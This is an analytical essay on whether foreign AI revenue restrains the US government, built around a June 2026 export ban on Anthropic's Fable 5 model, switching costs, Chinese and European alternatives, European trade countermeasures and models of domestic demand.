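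The unchanged revenue forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. FutureSearch's 80 percent range for the run rate was $58 billion to $149 billion during the ban, so a loss of several hundred million dollars would have been far too small to show up. FutureSearch also assumed that most of the business would continue, which was reasonable because the order left Claude Opus 4.8 and all of Anthropic's older models on sale.

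Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output (roughly 750,000 words) and Opus cost $25, so a customer who moved the same work to Opus still paid Anthropic half as much. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter. If the ban had cost it a tenth of that for 19 days, the loss would have been about $350 million, of which perhaps $120 million would have come from foreign customers. These rough estimates are probably too high, because Anthropic was smaller at the time of the ban and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days.

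Anthropic earned more in the third quarter than in the first two quarters combined, but this could have happened even if the ban had hurt the company badly while it lasted. The ban covered the last 18 days of June, so nearly all of the lost sales would have lowered second-quarter revenue, making the increase from the second quarter to the third look larger.

Other changes make the comparison still harder. Fable 5 was on sale for almost the whole third quarter, and on July 20 Anthropic also began including it in more expensive subscription plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes this change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* adds that three days of access was too short for customers to become dependent on the model. Even a perfect estimate of the total loss would combine foreign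 and American sales, because foreign and American customers lost access at the same time.

### What the order shows about restraint

Foreign revenue did not prevent the order, although Anthropic had already filed confidentially for its IPO and had a great deal to lose. By June 16, early in the ban, Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) had reported a tech industry source's warning that customers abroad would be more reluctant to commit to American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the ban showed that the strategy behind the exports program no longer mattered to decision-makers. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation against national security, and it kept Fable 5 under the ban for another two weeks.

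The ban is good evidence that officials will readily sacrifice a small amount of foreign revenue for a short time, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a larger loss. Most of Anthropic's foreign sales were never at risk, and officials may have expected the company to fix the flaw within days. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that weekend that the problem "should be easily resolved." Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter, which left little time to estimate lost sales.

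A government might also drop many such orders early because they would cost too much. Those decisions would rarely become public, so a single order that went ahead can't show how often concern about lost revenue prevents one.

### Why the government withdrew the order

The best-documented explanation for the end of the ban is that Anthropic changed the model's safeguards, though foreign revenue might also have helped. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rejected earlier changes as inadequate, and agency heads approved the later ones one by one. Lutnick's withdrawal notice also cited a new evaluation of the risks. But if weaker models could already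 do the same things, the fix can't have made the world much safer, and it may have mattered mostly because it gave officials a reason to back down.

Lobbying probably helped too, but it seems to have worked by giving the government what it wanted. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown spoke several times with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In September Lutnick told Axios, "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026). Anthropic's promises of early access and compute fit that description. A company that simply persuaded officials a rule was too costly would not normally have to give up so much.

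Harm to American users is also plausible. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse the ban because it deprived defenders of a useful tool. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned its legal basis and asked for answers by June 26. Commerce restored Mythos 5 that day to American organizations that protect critical infrastructure. Officials worried about domestic security would restore access to those organizations first, but so would officials who were simply being cautious, and the date may be a coincidence.

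There is less evidence that allied complaints mattered. Trump heard them in person at the G7, and Fable 5 returned to all countries at once. But the first group of approved organizations was American, and at the start of July allies still did not know when they would get Mythos 5. Macron's talk of "trusted partners" doesn't show that he influenced the June 26 letter, because Trump's June 2 executive order had already used the term.

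The evidence that lost revenue led to the withdrawal is weaker still. Officials attributed the withdrawal to the security review and Anthropic's cooperation, and the main accounts don't quote any of them mentioning sales. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the letter from the four House members, mentions American competitiveness, but none of its twelve questions is about lost sales. The controls ended on June 30, which was also the deadline for companies to apply to the AI exports program, but nothing else connects the two events.

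Technical fixes and Anthropic's undertakings together seem the most likely explanation. This conclusion relies heavily on the accounts of officials, who would rather say that a company fixed a problem than that they gave in to pressure. Domestic or foreign complaints could have made them accept a fix sooner. So could lost revenue, but this explanation has the least direct support.

### What a cleaner test would look like

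A better test would remove most of the other reasons for reversing the order.

| | June 2026 | A cleaner test |
|---|---|---|
| Who lost access | Everyone, including Americans | Foreign customers only |
| Time on sale before the order | Three days | At least a year, with revenue reported by country |
| Revenue at stake | A small part of foreign sales | Most of the developer's foreign sales |
| Technical flaw | A reported flaw that Anthropic could address | None, so a fix could not explain a reversal |
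| Relations with the government | Already hostile | Ordinary |

Suppose the United States required licenses for sales of an established model to a dozen countries and then began to grant exemptions. If revenue influenced those decisions, the largest markets should get exemptions first. Large markets are often close allies too, so it would be more useful to compare countries with similar security ties but different sales, such as two NATO members.

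OpenAI's gentler treatment is weak evidence that foreign revenue protects a developer. Its GPT-5.6 was on hold in early July while the company held daily technical talks with officials. OpenAI probably earns a larger share of its revenue abroad than Anthropic does, but two other differences could also explain the gentler treatment. OpenAI had not yet put the model on general sale, and it was on much better terms with the administration. At the G7, OpenAI's Sam Altman sat next to Trump while Amodei sat across the table.

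Government records could do more than another such episode to settle whether revenue affected the ban or its withdrawal. If Congress or a court obtained Commerce's internal messages from June, they might show whether anyone estimated the lost foreign sales before the order or discussed them before the withdrawal. If nobody did, it would be hard to argue that revenue affected either decision, except through complaints from people who had made their own estimates.

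## Whether foreign customers could withhold their money

During the June 2026 ban, foreigners stopped paying for Anthropic's newest models because the US government had cut them off. Revenue could restrain that government only if customers chose to stop paying in protest at something it had done. Each customer would need another supplier and would have to be able to afford the switch. Even then, the US government would hardly notice one departure, so many customers would have to leave at about the same time.

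### The cost of switching

A programmer can connect a simple piece of software to a different model in an afternoon. A bank that has built hundreds of processes around Claude needs much longer. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so the bank has to test everything again. It also has to get its security staff to approve the new supplier and retrain its employees. Marciniak notes that European competition authorities have identified switching costs as a possible source of lock-in.

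Customers can do much of the work of switching suppliers in advance. Woodward and Rogoyski, who study technology policy at the University of Surrey, want governments to encourage organizations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments. They also recommend keeping a model on local computers and regularly practicing the switch to it. A bank that had done all this could leave a supplier within days, so its threat to leave would be much more credible.

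### Why each country would rather let the others leave

Suppose ten countries buy AI from American developers, and each would lose $1 billion a year by leaving, through switching costs and worse models. Each departure makes the US government a little more careful, which is worth $0.3 billion a year to each of the ten countries, including those that stay.

| What the other nine countries do | Result for a country that stays | Result for a country that leaves |
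|---|---|---|
| All stay | $0 | −$0.7 billion |
| All leave | +$2.7 billion | +$2.0 billion |

All ten would be $2 billion better off if they left together. But whatever the others do, each country is $0.7 billion better off staying, so none of them leaves. The incentive to stay may be stronger in practice, because departing customers free up chips, and those who remain might get faster service or a discount.

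Countries that can bind themselves to act together avoid this problem. If four of the ten left as a bloc, each would pay $1 billion and gain $1.2 billion from Washington's greater care, so leaving would be worthwhile even if the other six stayed. Three countries would not be enough. The example assumes that every departure has the same effect, which favors small blocs. If Washington ignored the first five departures, a bloc of four would pay $4 billion in total and gain nothing.

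Companies within each country face the same problem more severely. A German carmaker that stopped using the best AI model would have no measurable effect on American policy, and it might lose sales to a French competitor that kept using it. A government would therefore probably have to organize a large boycott or make it compulsory.

### Kimi K3 and other open-weight models

The most capable non-American alternatives are Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its 2.8 trillion parameters later that month. Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the evaluator Arena's broad ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

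Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. He took each open model's score on an index of many tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index.

| Open-weight models | Compared at | Time behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
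| Best open models, average (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3 (Raschka) | Release of its parameters in July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open model (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 177 days |
| GLM-5.3, on hacking tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

For most office work, a customer would lose little by going back three months, to what it could buy in September. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model second on a test of realistic office tasks, with 1,543 points to Fable 5's 1,574. If the scores follow the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win only about 54 percent of direct comparisons. However, Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Axios had reported that Kimi K3 was 40 percent cheaper, probably because it compared list prices rather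 than the cost of finishing a task.

The gap is much larger in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by two government bodies using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. But a national security agency looking for flaws in its own systems would lose a great deal by switching to Kimi K3.

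Running Kimi K3 also takes more hardware than most companies own. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips, so most customers would rent access from a cloud company. If a Dutch insurer moved from Claude to Kimi on Amazon's servers, Anthropic would lose the sale, but the insurer would still depend on an American company.

A big advantage of downloaded parameters is that no government can switch them off, but access to future versions is less secure. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. American restrictions would also affect customers abroad, many of whom would want to run the models on American clouds.

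### Mistral and national computing programs

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the best-known European developer. It would give customers a supplier outside both American and Chinese control, but it is far too small to replace its American rivals. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Mistral's revenue run rate had passed $400 million. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably sell about a hundred times that much outside the United States. Mistral has no doubt grown since, but it would struggle to find enough chips if even a tenth of the two companies' foreign customers switched to it at once.

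The quality of the alternatives is also a problem. According to the Center for a New American Security, whose figures Woodward and Rogoyski use, the fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from the United States or China. The two countries also control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models.

Governments elsewhere are spending a lot to change this. The European Union's InvestAI program aims to mobilize €200 billion, and the original plan included four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of seven. Seven would have about 700,000 chips in total, not many more than the 550,000 that SpaceX's AI business already has at one site, Colossus 2. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and one cluster for training frontier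 models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Many of these programs also rely on the American suppliers they are meant to replace. About 70 percent of the national projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but to get American chips it accepted limits on its cooperation with China. A country that depends on American chips can hardly threaten to stop buying American technology.

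### Which kinds of independence are feasible

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to training frontier models independently. They think most other countries should aim for cheaper kinds of control.

| Kind of independence | What the country gets | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Domestic computers that serve open-weight or licensed models to the government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
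| Control of data | Legal power over data and the right to audit models | Modest, mainly legal work |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skilled staff | The ability to judge models and operate them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

They also want governments to negotiate standing guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. Such guarantees would help against a careless cutoff like the one in June, but probably not against a deliberate one.

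The option in the first row matters most for withholding money, because it would let a government stop paying without shutting down its own services. It would do little for private companies, which supply most of the revenue. A few hundred million dollars of computers could keep hospitals and power grids running on Kimi, but that wouldn't be enough to replace Claude for every business in Germany.

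Moonshot's own record is the best argument against Woodward and Rogoyski's pessimism about training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, with less than a tenth of the computation used for OpenAI's GPT-5, though the figure is speculative because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much it used. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with GPT-5's 150, so training a model that nearly matches the leaders evidently costs much less than training a leading one.

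Europe could afford to follow the leading developers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion to train a leading model in late 2027, and almost $40 billion to build a one-gigawatt data center. These sums are large for Kenya or even Britain, but the EU hopes to mobilize several times as much. To be able to stop buying from those developers, the EU would need only a model that its businesses would tolerate, even if it weren't the world's best.

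Woodward and Rogoyski would reply that money alone does not buy the know-how of the leading laboratories. They are probably right that small countries should not try. Their case is weaker for the EU as a whole, but a European Moonshot would take years to build, so it would not help in a dispute next spring.

### What governments have done to American sellers

A government can overcome the collective-action problem among its own companies by taxing a foreign seller, restricting it or refusing to buy from it. European governments and regulators used or considered several such measures against American technology companies in 2025 and 2026. None was mainly about AI models, and none was a response to American behavior toward a third country.

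Governments can most easily start with their own procurement, because they can change what they buy without anyone's permission. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving its email off Microsoft's software in October 2025. In January 2026, France said that its civil servants would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video service by 2027. These decisions cost American companies a tiny amount in sales, and there is no sign that the decisions influenced the US government.

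Digital taxes have provoked a much stronger reaction. They typically take 2 or 3 percent of large companies' revenue from advertising, online marketplaces and similar services, and mostly don't apply to sales of access to AI models. On June 26, 2026, President Trump threatened an immediate 100 percent tariff on all goods from any European country that taxed American companies this way, according to Xinhua's *欧盟回应特朗普关税威胁* (惠, 2026). Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes the threat more narrowly, as aimed at countries planning new taxes. The Commission promised a swift response to any such tariff. Macron has said that France will keep its tax, but Canada dropped its own within days under American pressure in 2025.

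US officials have made similar threats over the EU's enforcement of its technology rules. In November 2025 Lutnick offered to discuss lower steel and aluminum tariffs if Europe took a "balanced approach" to digital regulation (Schild, *US Coercion and EU Responses*, 2025). After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026, Trump vowed new tariffs, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026). That same week, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted an investigation that could lead to further penalties.

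Data rules could do more damage to American AI companies than taxes, since they can make it illegal to send some personal data from Europe to the United States. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the previous transfer agreement, but companies could still transfer data under standard contracts if they protected it well enough. In September 2025 a lower EU court rejected a challenge to the current agreement, so American companies can still use it. The French lawmaker who brought the case has appealed.

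The EU's most powerful measure is the anti-coercion instrument, a 2023 law for responding to economic blackmail by foreign governments. The European Parliament's *MEPs adopt new trade tool to defend EU from economic blackmail* lists restrictions on trade, investment and public contracts among the possible responses. CEPA, a think tank, names cloud services and app stores as possible targets, and access to AI models would be an obvious addition.

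The EU has never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. It came closest in January 2026, when Trump threatened 10 percent tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland. The threat revived discussion of the instrument in Brussels, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*. Trump then withdrew the threat. The prospect of European retaliation may have contributed to his decision, but US stocks had also fallen sharply and NATO had offered him talks on Arctic security.

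Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argue in *Europe needs new trade tools* that Europe lacks the political will to use the law. The law's voting rule makes this harder, because at least 15 of the 27 member states must agree that coercion is taking place before the EU can respond. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a paper by the European research group Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO), examined 27 episodes of economic pressure on member states since 2016. None directly affected more than seven countries, so those affected never made up the required majority. As in the example of the ten countries, most governments are reluctant to risk a trade war over someone else's problem.

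A cutoff of AI models would hit all 27 EU members at once, so the votes might be easier to find. The law would not apply to an American cyberattack on China, because it covers attempts to force a policy on the EU or one of its members. European governments would then need some other reason to punish American companies.

Europe is also badly placed for a trade war over AI, because it sells so much to the United States. EU companies exported about €530 billion of goods there in 2024, more than ten times what Anthropic and OpenAI now earn outside the United States. When Washington responds to a technology measure with tariffs on cars and medicine, European governments have more to lose than American AI developers do. Europe might do better to withhold something other than its purchases. The law firm Steptoe suggests that the EU could use the instrument to hold back exports from ASML.

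### American cloud sales after the 2013 surveillance disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting foreigners' data from American internet companies. Foreign customers should have been likely to withhold their money in this case, because the US government had acted against them directly and they had good reason to think it would continue.

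In August 2013 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that American cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. The lower figure assumed that they would eventually lose 10 percent of the foreign market to competitors, and the higher one 20 percent. James Staten of the research firm Forrester estimated that losses could reach $180 billion by 2016, including business lost from American customers and losses at foreign cloud companies caused by their own governments' spying. Castro drew on a survey in which 56 percent of respondents outside the United States said they were now less likely to use an American provider, though only 10 percent had canceled a project.

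Sales grew quickly anyway. Revenue at Amazon's cloud division, the largest, rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. That figure includes domestic sales, and growth doesn't refute the forecasts, which were about sales that companies would otherwise have made. Market shares are a better test. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, found that European companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and then stayed there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent. American companies might have gained even more without the disclosures, but they didn't lose a tenth of the market.

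Some customers did leave. The German government dropped the American telephone company Verizon in 2014, partly over NSA surveillance, and Cisco reported a sharp fall in orders from China. Most of these customers were governments or were in a country that already wanted to buy less from America.

In 2016 Microsoft began offering worried customers another option, a cloud service in Germany in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to the data. The service was reasonably safe, but it cost more and lacked some features. German businesses mostly decided that it was not worth the extra money, and in 2018 Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it.

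The fear of losses may have had more effect than the losses themselves. In December 2013, technology executives pressed President Obama to reform surveillance, and a month later he ordered agencies to give foreigners' data some of the protections that Americans' data had. The change was modest, and it was also partly a response to diplomatic anger, including over the NSA's monitoring of German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Officials who remember how little the cloud companies lost may take warnings of lost revenue less seriously next time.

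The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways that make customers more likely to leave than they were in 2013. Spying did not interrupt anyone's service, whereas a customer notices immediately when a model disappears. Switching models is also usually easier than moving years of stored data. Neither difference would matter much for an act that did not affect the customer's own service or data.

### Whether the seller or the buyer has more to lose

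Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for an American model and gets $3 million of value from it. A rival model delivers 10 percent less value and costs $800,000. Switching costs the company $300,000 of value and saves it $200,000, so the lasting annual loss is

*gV* − *d*,

or $100,000, where *V* is the value of the better model, *g* is the fraction lost by switching and *d* is the saving in price. The developer loses $1 million of sales. On this contract the seller is clearly more vulnerable than the buyer.

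The balance changes if the model becomes ten times as useful and prices stay the same.

| Value of the better model (*V*) | Value lost by switching (*g*) | Buyer's annual loss | Seller's lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 10% | $0.1 million | $1 million |
| $30 million | 10% | $2.8 million | $1 million |
| $30 million | 2% | $0.4 million | $1 million |

More useful models therefore tie buyers more closely to the leading seller unless the alternatives catch up at least as fast as the value grows. A steady lag of three or four months may not be enough to prevent this. The four-month lag on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, and if progress speeds up, four months will cover a larger difference in ability. If progress slows, the alternatives will catch up and buyers will gain influence.

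Developers can also raise their prices. In the second row, the developer could charge up to $3.8 million before the customer would do better by switching. At that price, the developer would earn more from the customer and lose more if the customer left, while the customer would have almost no reason to stay. A developer that charges much less than its model is worth keeps its customers dependent, which suits a home government that wants freedom to act.

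The table's figures are for a single buyer leaving alone. If foreign customers left together, providers of the alternatives would run short of chips and their services would become slower and more expensive, so the average buyer would lose more than the table shows. That makes foreign buyers as a group more vulnerable than American sellers at present, even though many individual customers would lose little by leaving. The sellers' advantage is smallest in routine office work, where Kimi is nearly as good as the American models, and largest in cybersecurity and other work that needs the best available model.

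Woodward and Rogoyski think that developers and foreign users depend on each other, and that the revenue makes cutting users off commercially unattractive, although they concede that the June order overrode this incentive. They compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries the use of its GPS satellites, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though the two had been allies for decades. Galileo opened for general use in December 2016, more than ten years after European governments committed to it. If foreign customers leave American AI in the same way, developers could lose the revenue for good, long after the officials who drove the customers away have left their jobs.

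## Whether domestic demand could replace foreign sales

If Anthropic lost every foreign customer and its remaining sales then grew as fast as its total revenue did between the second and third quarters of 2026, it would regain its old revenue in about three months. This doesn't show that foreign customers would be easy to replace, because the growth rate includes those customers and the calculation counts purchases that Americans would have made anyway.

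### How long domestic sales take to catch up

If a fraction *f* of revenue disappears, domestic sales have to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*) to restore the old total. After losing a third of its revenue, a developer therefore has to increase the rest by half. Sales that grow at a rate *g* per quarter multiply by (1 + *g*)ᵗ in *t* quarters, so the time needed is

*t* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(1 + *g*).

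Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent from the second quarter to the third. If it lost foreign sales that made up one third of its revenue, domestic sales growing at that rate would make up the loss in about three months (0.405/0.385 quarters). At 10 percent growth per quarter, it would take just over a year.

| Growth per quarter | Quarters to replace a quarter of revenue | A third | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
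| 47% | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 23% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 8.3 | 14.2 |

Anthropic's latest pace is closer to 23 percent, since Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. The 5 percent row is based on data from Ramp, a corporate card company that tracks purchases by its American business customers. Their AI spending rose 1.65 percent in October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*), or about 5 percent a quarter.

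The 47 and 23 percent growth rates cover all of Anthropic's customers, and domestic sales may have grown more slowly. If the foreign share of revenue rose from 30 to 36 percent between the second quarter and the third, domestic revenue grew 34 percent. At that rate, domestic growth would take about a quarter and a half to replace the lost foreign revenue.

Ramp's figure at least measures American spending, but it covers only one company's customers in a single month. Token spending on Anthropic in that sample rose just 0.5 percent in October. At that rate, replacing a third of revenue would take almost seven years. Nolan reports that Anthropic's total revenue grew 144 percent from the first quarter to the second, and at that earlier rate the formula gives six weeks. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and expected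 growth to pick up again. Because growth varies this much, the formula is more useful for comparing cases than for predicting a date.

### Why recovering the old revenue is not enough

Domestic sales replace foreign ones only if they would not have happened otherwise, and American sales would have grown even if the foreign customers had stayed. If domestic and foreign sales would both have grown at the same steady rate, a developer that lost a third of its revenue would always be a third smaller than it would have been. It would also reach each later level of revenue behind schedule, by the replacement time *t*.

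A delay matters because Anthropic based its compute contracts on rapid growth. The company warns in its prospectus, quoted by Kahn, that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." It also expects its growth rate to decline over time.

The delay gets longer if the domestic market fills up sooner than the world market would have. Suppose Anthropic could eventually sell $400 billion a year worldwide, half of it in the United States. (Both figures are invented.) Suppose also that its growth slows as it approaches the limit, so that the annual growth rate, compounded continuously, is

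*r*(1 − *R*/*K*),

where *R* is current annual revenue, *K* is the limit, and *r* is 100 percent. With these values, the worldwide path starts at about 23 percent a quarter, which matches the recent pace.

| October of | With foreign customers | Domestic customers only |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $68 billion | $45 billion |
| 2027 | $143 billion | $88 billion |
| 2028 | $241 billion | $136 billion |
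| 2029 | $322 billion | $171 billion |
| 2030 | $367 billion | $188 billion |

With only domestic customers, Anthropic gets back to $68 billion in seven months. It reaches $143 billion 14 months later than it would have with foreign customers, and it never reaches $241 billion. A larger market would reduce the loss but not eliminate it. If the limits were ten times as high, domestic sales would reach the worldwide path's October 2027 level only about five months late, but in October 2030 they would still be about 43 percent below the worldwide path, compared with 49 percent in the table.

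Anthropic would probably survive on the lower-revenue path. If costs other than compute stayed at 27% of revenue, it would fall about $60 billion short of its existing purchase commitments before revenue caught up, but its cash could cover the shortfall. However, a company heading for $188 billion in annual revenue would order far fewer chips for the 2030s than one heading for $367 billion.

### Short of compute or short of customers

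Domestic buyers could quickly replace more of the lost foreign sales if what keeps them from buying more now is a shortage of compute rather than a lack of demand. A developer short of compute, like Alder in the earlier example, has customers waiting at home and can sell them the freed capacity almost at once. Birch, which is short of customers, already has chips that nobody at home wants to pay for, and losing foreign customers would leave more of them unused.

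Anthropic still appeared to be short of compute in the third quarter of 2026, when it paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term capacity. Its prospectus describes the market for compute as "intensely competitive," according to Forlini. The cloud companies are in a similar position. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in late October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (quoted in Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). Some of the capacity Microsoft expected from outside suppliers had arrived late. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled over the year.

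Chip rental prices suggest that the shortage continued through November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, one of Nvidia's recent chips, at $9.52 an hour on November 28, up 4.7 percent in a week. The B300, a more expensive version, fell 5.7 percent to $10.85. Rental prices for the older H100 and H200 also rose, and customers would probably abandon those chips first in a glut. But weekly prices are noisy, and the rises were not large.

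A shortage of chips doesn't prove that American customers are waiting to buy. AI developers account for a large part of the demand for cloud companies' services, and Anthropic uses most of its compute for purposes other than serving customers, such as research. It could therefore be badly short of chips even if no American customers were waiting.

Falling prices are the best evidence that the shortage of computing capacity for customers, as opposed to research, may be easing. American businesses on Ramp paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September, according to Fortune (2026), and Kharazian found a further 21 percent drop in the month to October. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A company that cannot meet demand at its current price has little reason to lower it,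 though competition or models that are cheaper to run could also explain the cuts.

On balance, Anthropic still looks short of compute, but it might have to cut prices to sell all the freed capacity at home. The size of the cut would depend on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls 1 percent. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic sells about $45 billion a year to Americans and $23 billion to foreigners, so Americans would have to use about 50 percent more to replace foreign use. The table assumes that any price cut applies to every American customer.

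| Domestic demand | Price cut needed | Domestic revenue afterwards | Lost sales replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough customers already waiting | None | $68 billion | 100% |
| Elasticity of 3 | 13% | $59 billion | 62% |
| Elasticity of 2 | 18% | $55 billion | 45% |
| Elasticity of 1 | 33% | $45 billion | 0% |

In the last row, all the chips are in use again, but Anthropic has earned no additional revenue. High use of the freed chips would therefore not show that domestic customers had replaced the lost foreign revenue.

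The evidence on elasticity is mixed. Morningstar's interview cites Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites. In July, Vercel's token use rose 59 percent and its spending 37 percent while the average price fell 13.6 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 3 if the price caused all of the increase. Among Ramp's customers, a 21 percent fall in price and a 1.65 percent rise in spending imply about 29 percent more tokens and an elasticity just above 1. Neither figure isolates the effect of price, because Vercel's use was probably growing for other reasons and Ramp's average price falls whenever customers switch to a cheaper model. But Ramp covers many more companies, so an elasticity nearer 1 than 3 seems the safer guess for now.

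Replacing foreign sales would be harder if Anthropic and OpenAI lost their foreign customers at the same time. Together they sell about $42 billion a year abroad and about $66 billion domestically, so Americans would have to spend 64 percent more to make up for the loss. Each company would also be trying to sell its freed capacity to the other's customers, which would push prices down further.

### American business spending

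Most American businesses that are likely to buy AI soon may already be buying it. In October, 56.8 percent of businesses on Ramp paid for AI; 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Anthropic's figure had been 43.8 percent in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Large increases in revenue will therefore have to come mostly from existing customers spending more, and very few of them spend much.

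| Businesses on Ramp | Monthly AI spending per employee, reported in June 2026 | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (median) | $7,500 | $7,400 | $10,200 |
| Top 10% | $611 | About $650 | $801 |
| Median business | $11.38 | About $12 | $16.32 |

The June figures are from The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*, and the July figures are from PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). The top 1 percent cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August, so the rise was not steady. The companies in each group may also change from month to month.

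Atlanta Fed (2026), a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, supports the figure of $16.32 a month, or $196 a year, for the median business. More than half of the firms surveyed expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in all of 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800.

According to Kharazian, who is Ramp's lead economist, 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. He is presumably generalizing from Ramp's customers, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cautions that the index measures payments within Ramp's own sample of more than 85,000 businesses. If the figure is roughly right for American sales as a whole, replacing a lost third of revenue would take one of the following, or some mixture of them:

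- The top 1 percent spend 63 percent more.
- The other 99 percent spend three and a half times as much.

Small businesses could manage the second in principle. At $57 per employee a month, the median business would still spend less than a tenth of what the top 10 percent spend. But the recent data show no sign that this is about to happen, since the median rose by only 93 cents in October.

Relying on the top 1 percent is risky because most are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital, and their budgets tend to rise and fall together. If losing foreign markets made investors more pessimistic about AI, some of these companies would have trouble raising money, and Anthropic could lose domestic sales just when it needed more of them. Few customers have promised to keep buying. Anthropic's contracted future revenue was $13.8 billion at the end of September,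 according to Sacra, less than it had earned in the previous quarter.

American spending is also concentrated in one kind of work. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and the amount had fallen since the summer. Customer support's share grew from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. Kharazian expects support teams to favor cheap, fast models, so they would use a lot of computing capacity but bring in less money than programmers.

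Companies still have plenty of room in their budgets for AI. It made up less than 1 percent of total spending even among the quarter of businesses that spend the most on it, according to Kharazian's *AI spend is still tiny next to total enterprise spend* (2026). Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that businesses' annual spending on AI, excluding model development, rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, and that 55 percent of the new spending came from new budgets instead of existing ones for software or labor. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and its estimate does not appear to be limited to the United States. Even so, growth of that size seems inconsistent with the idea that American demand is nearly exhausted.

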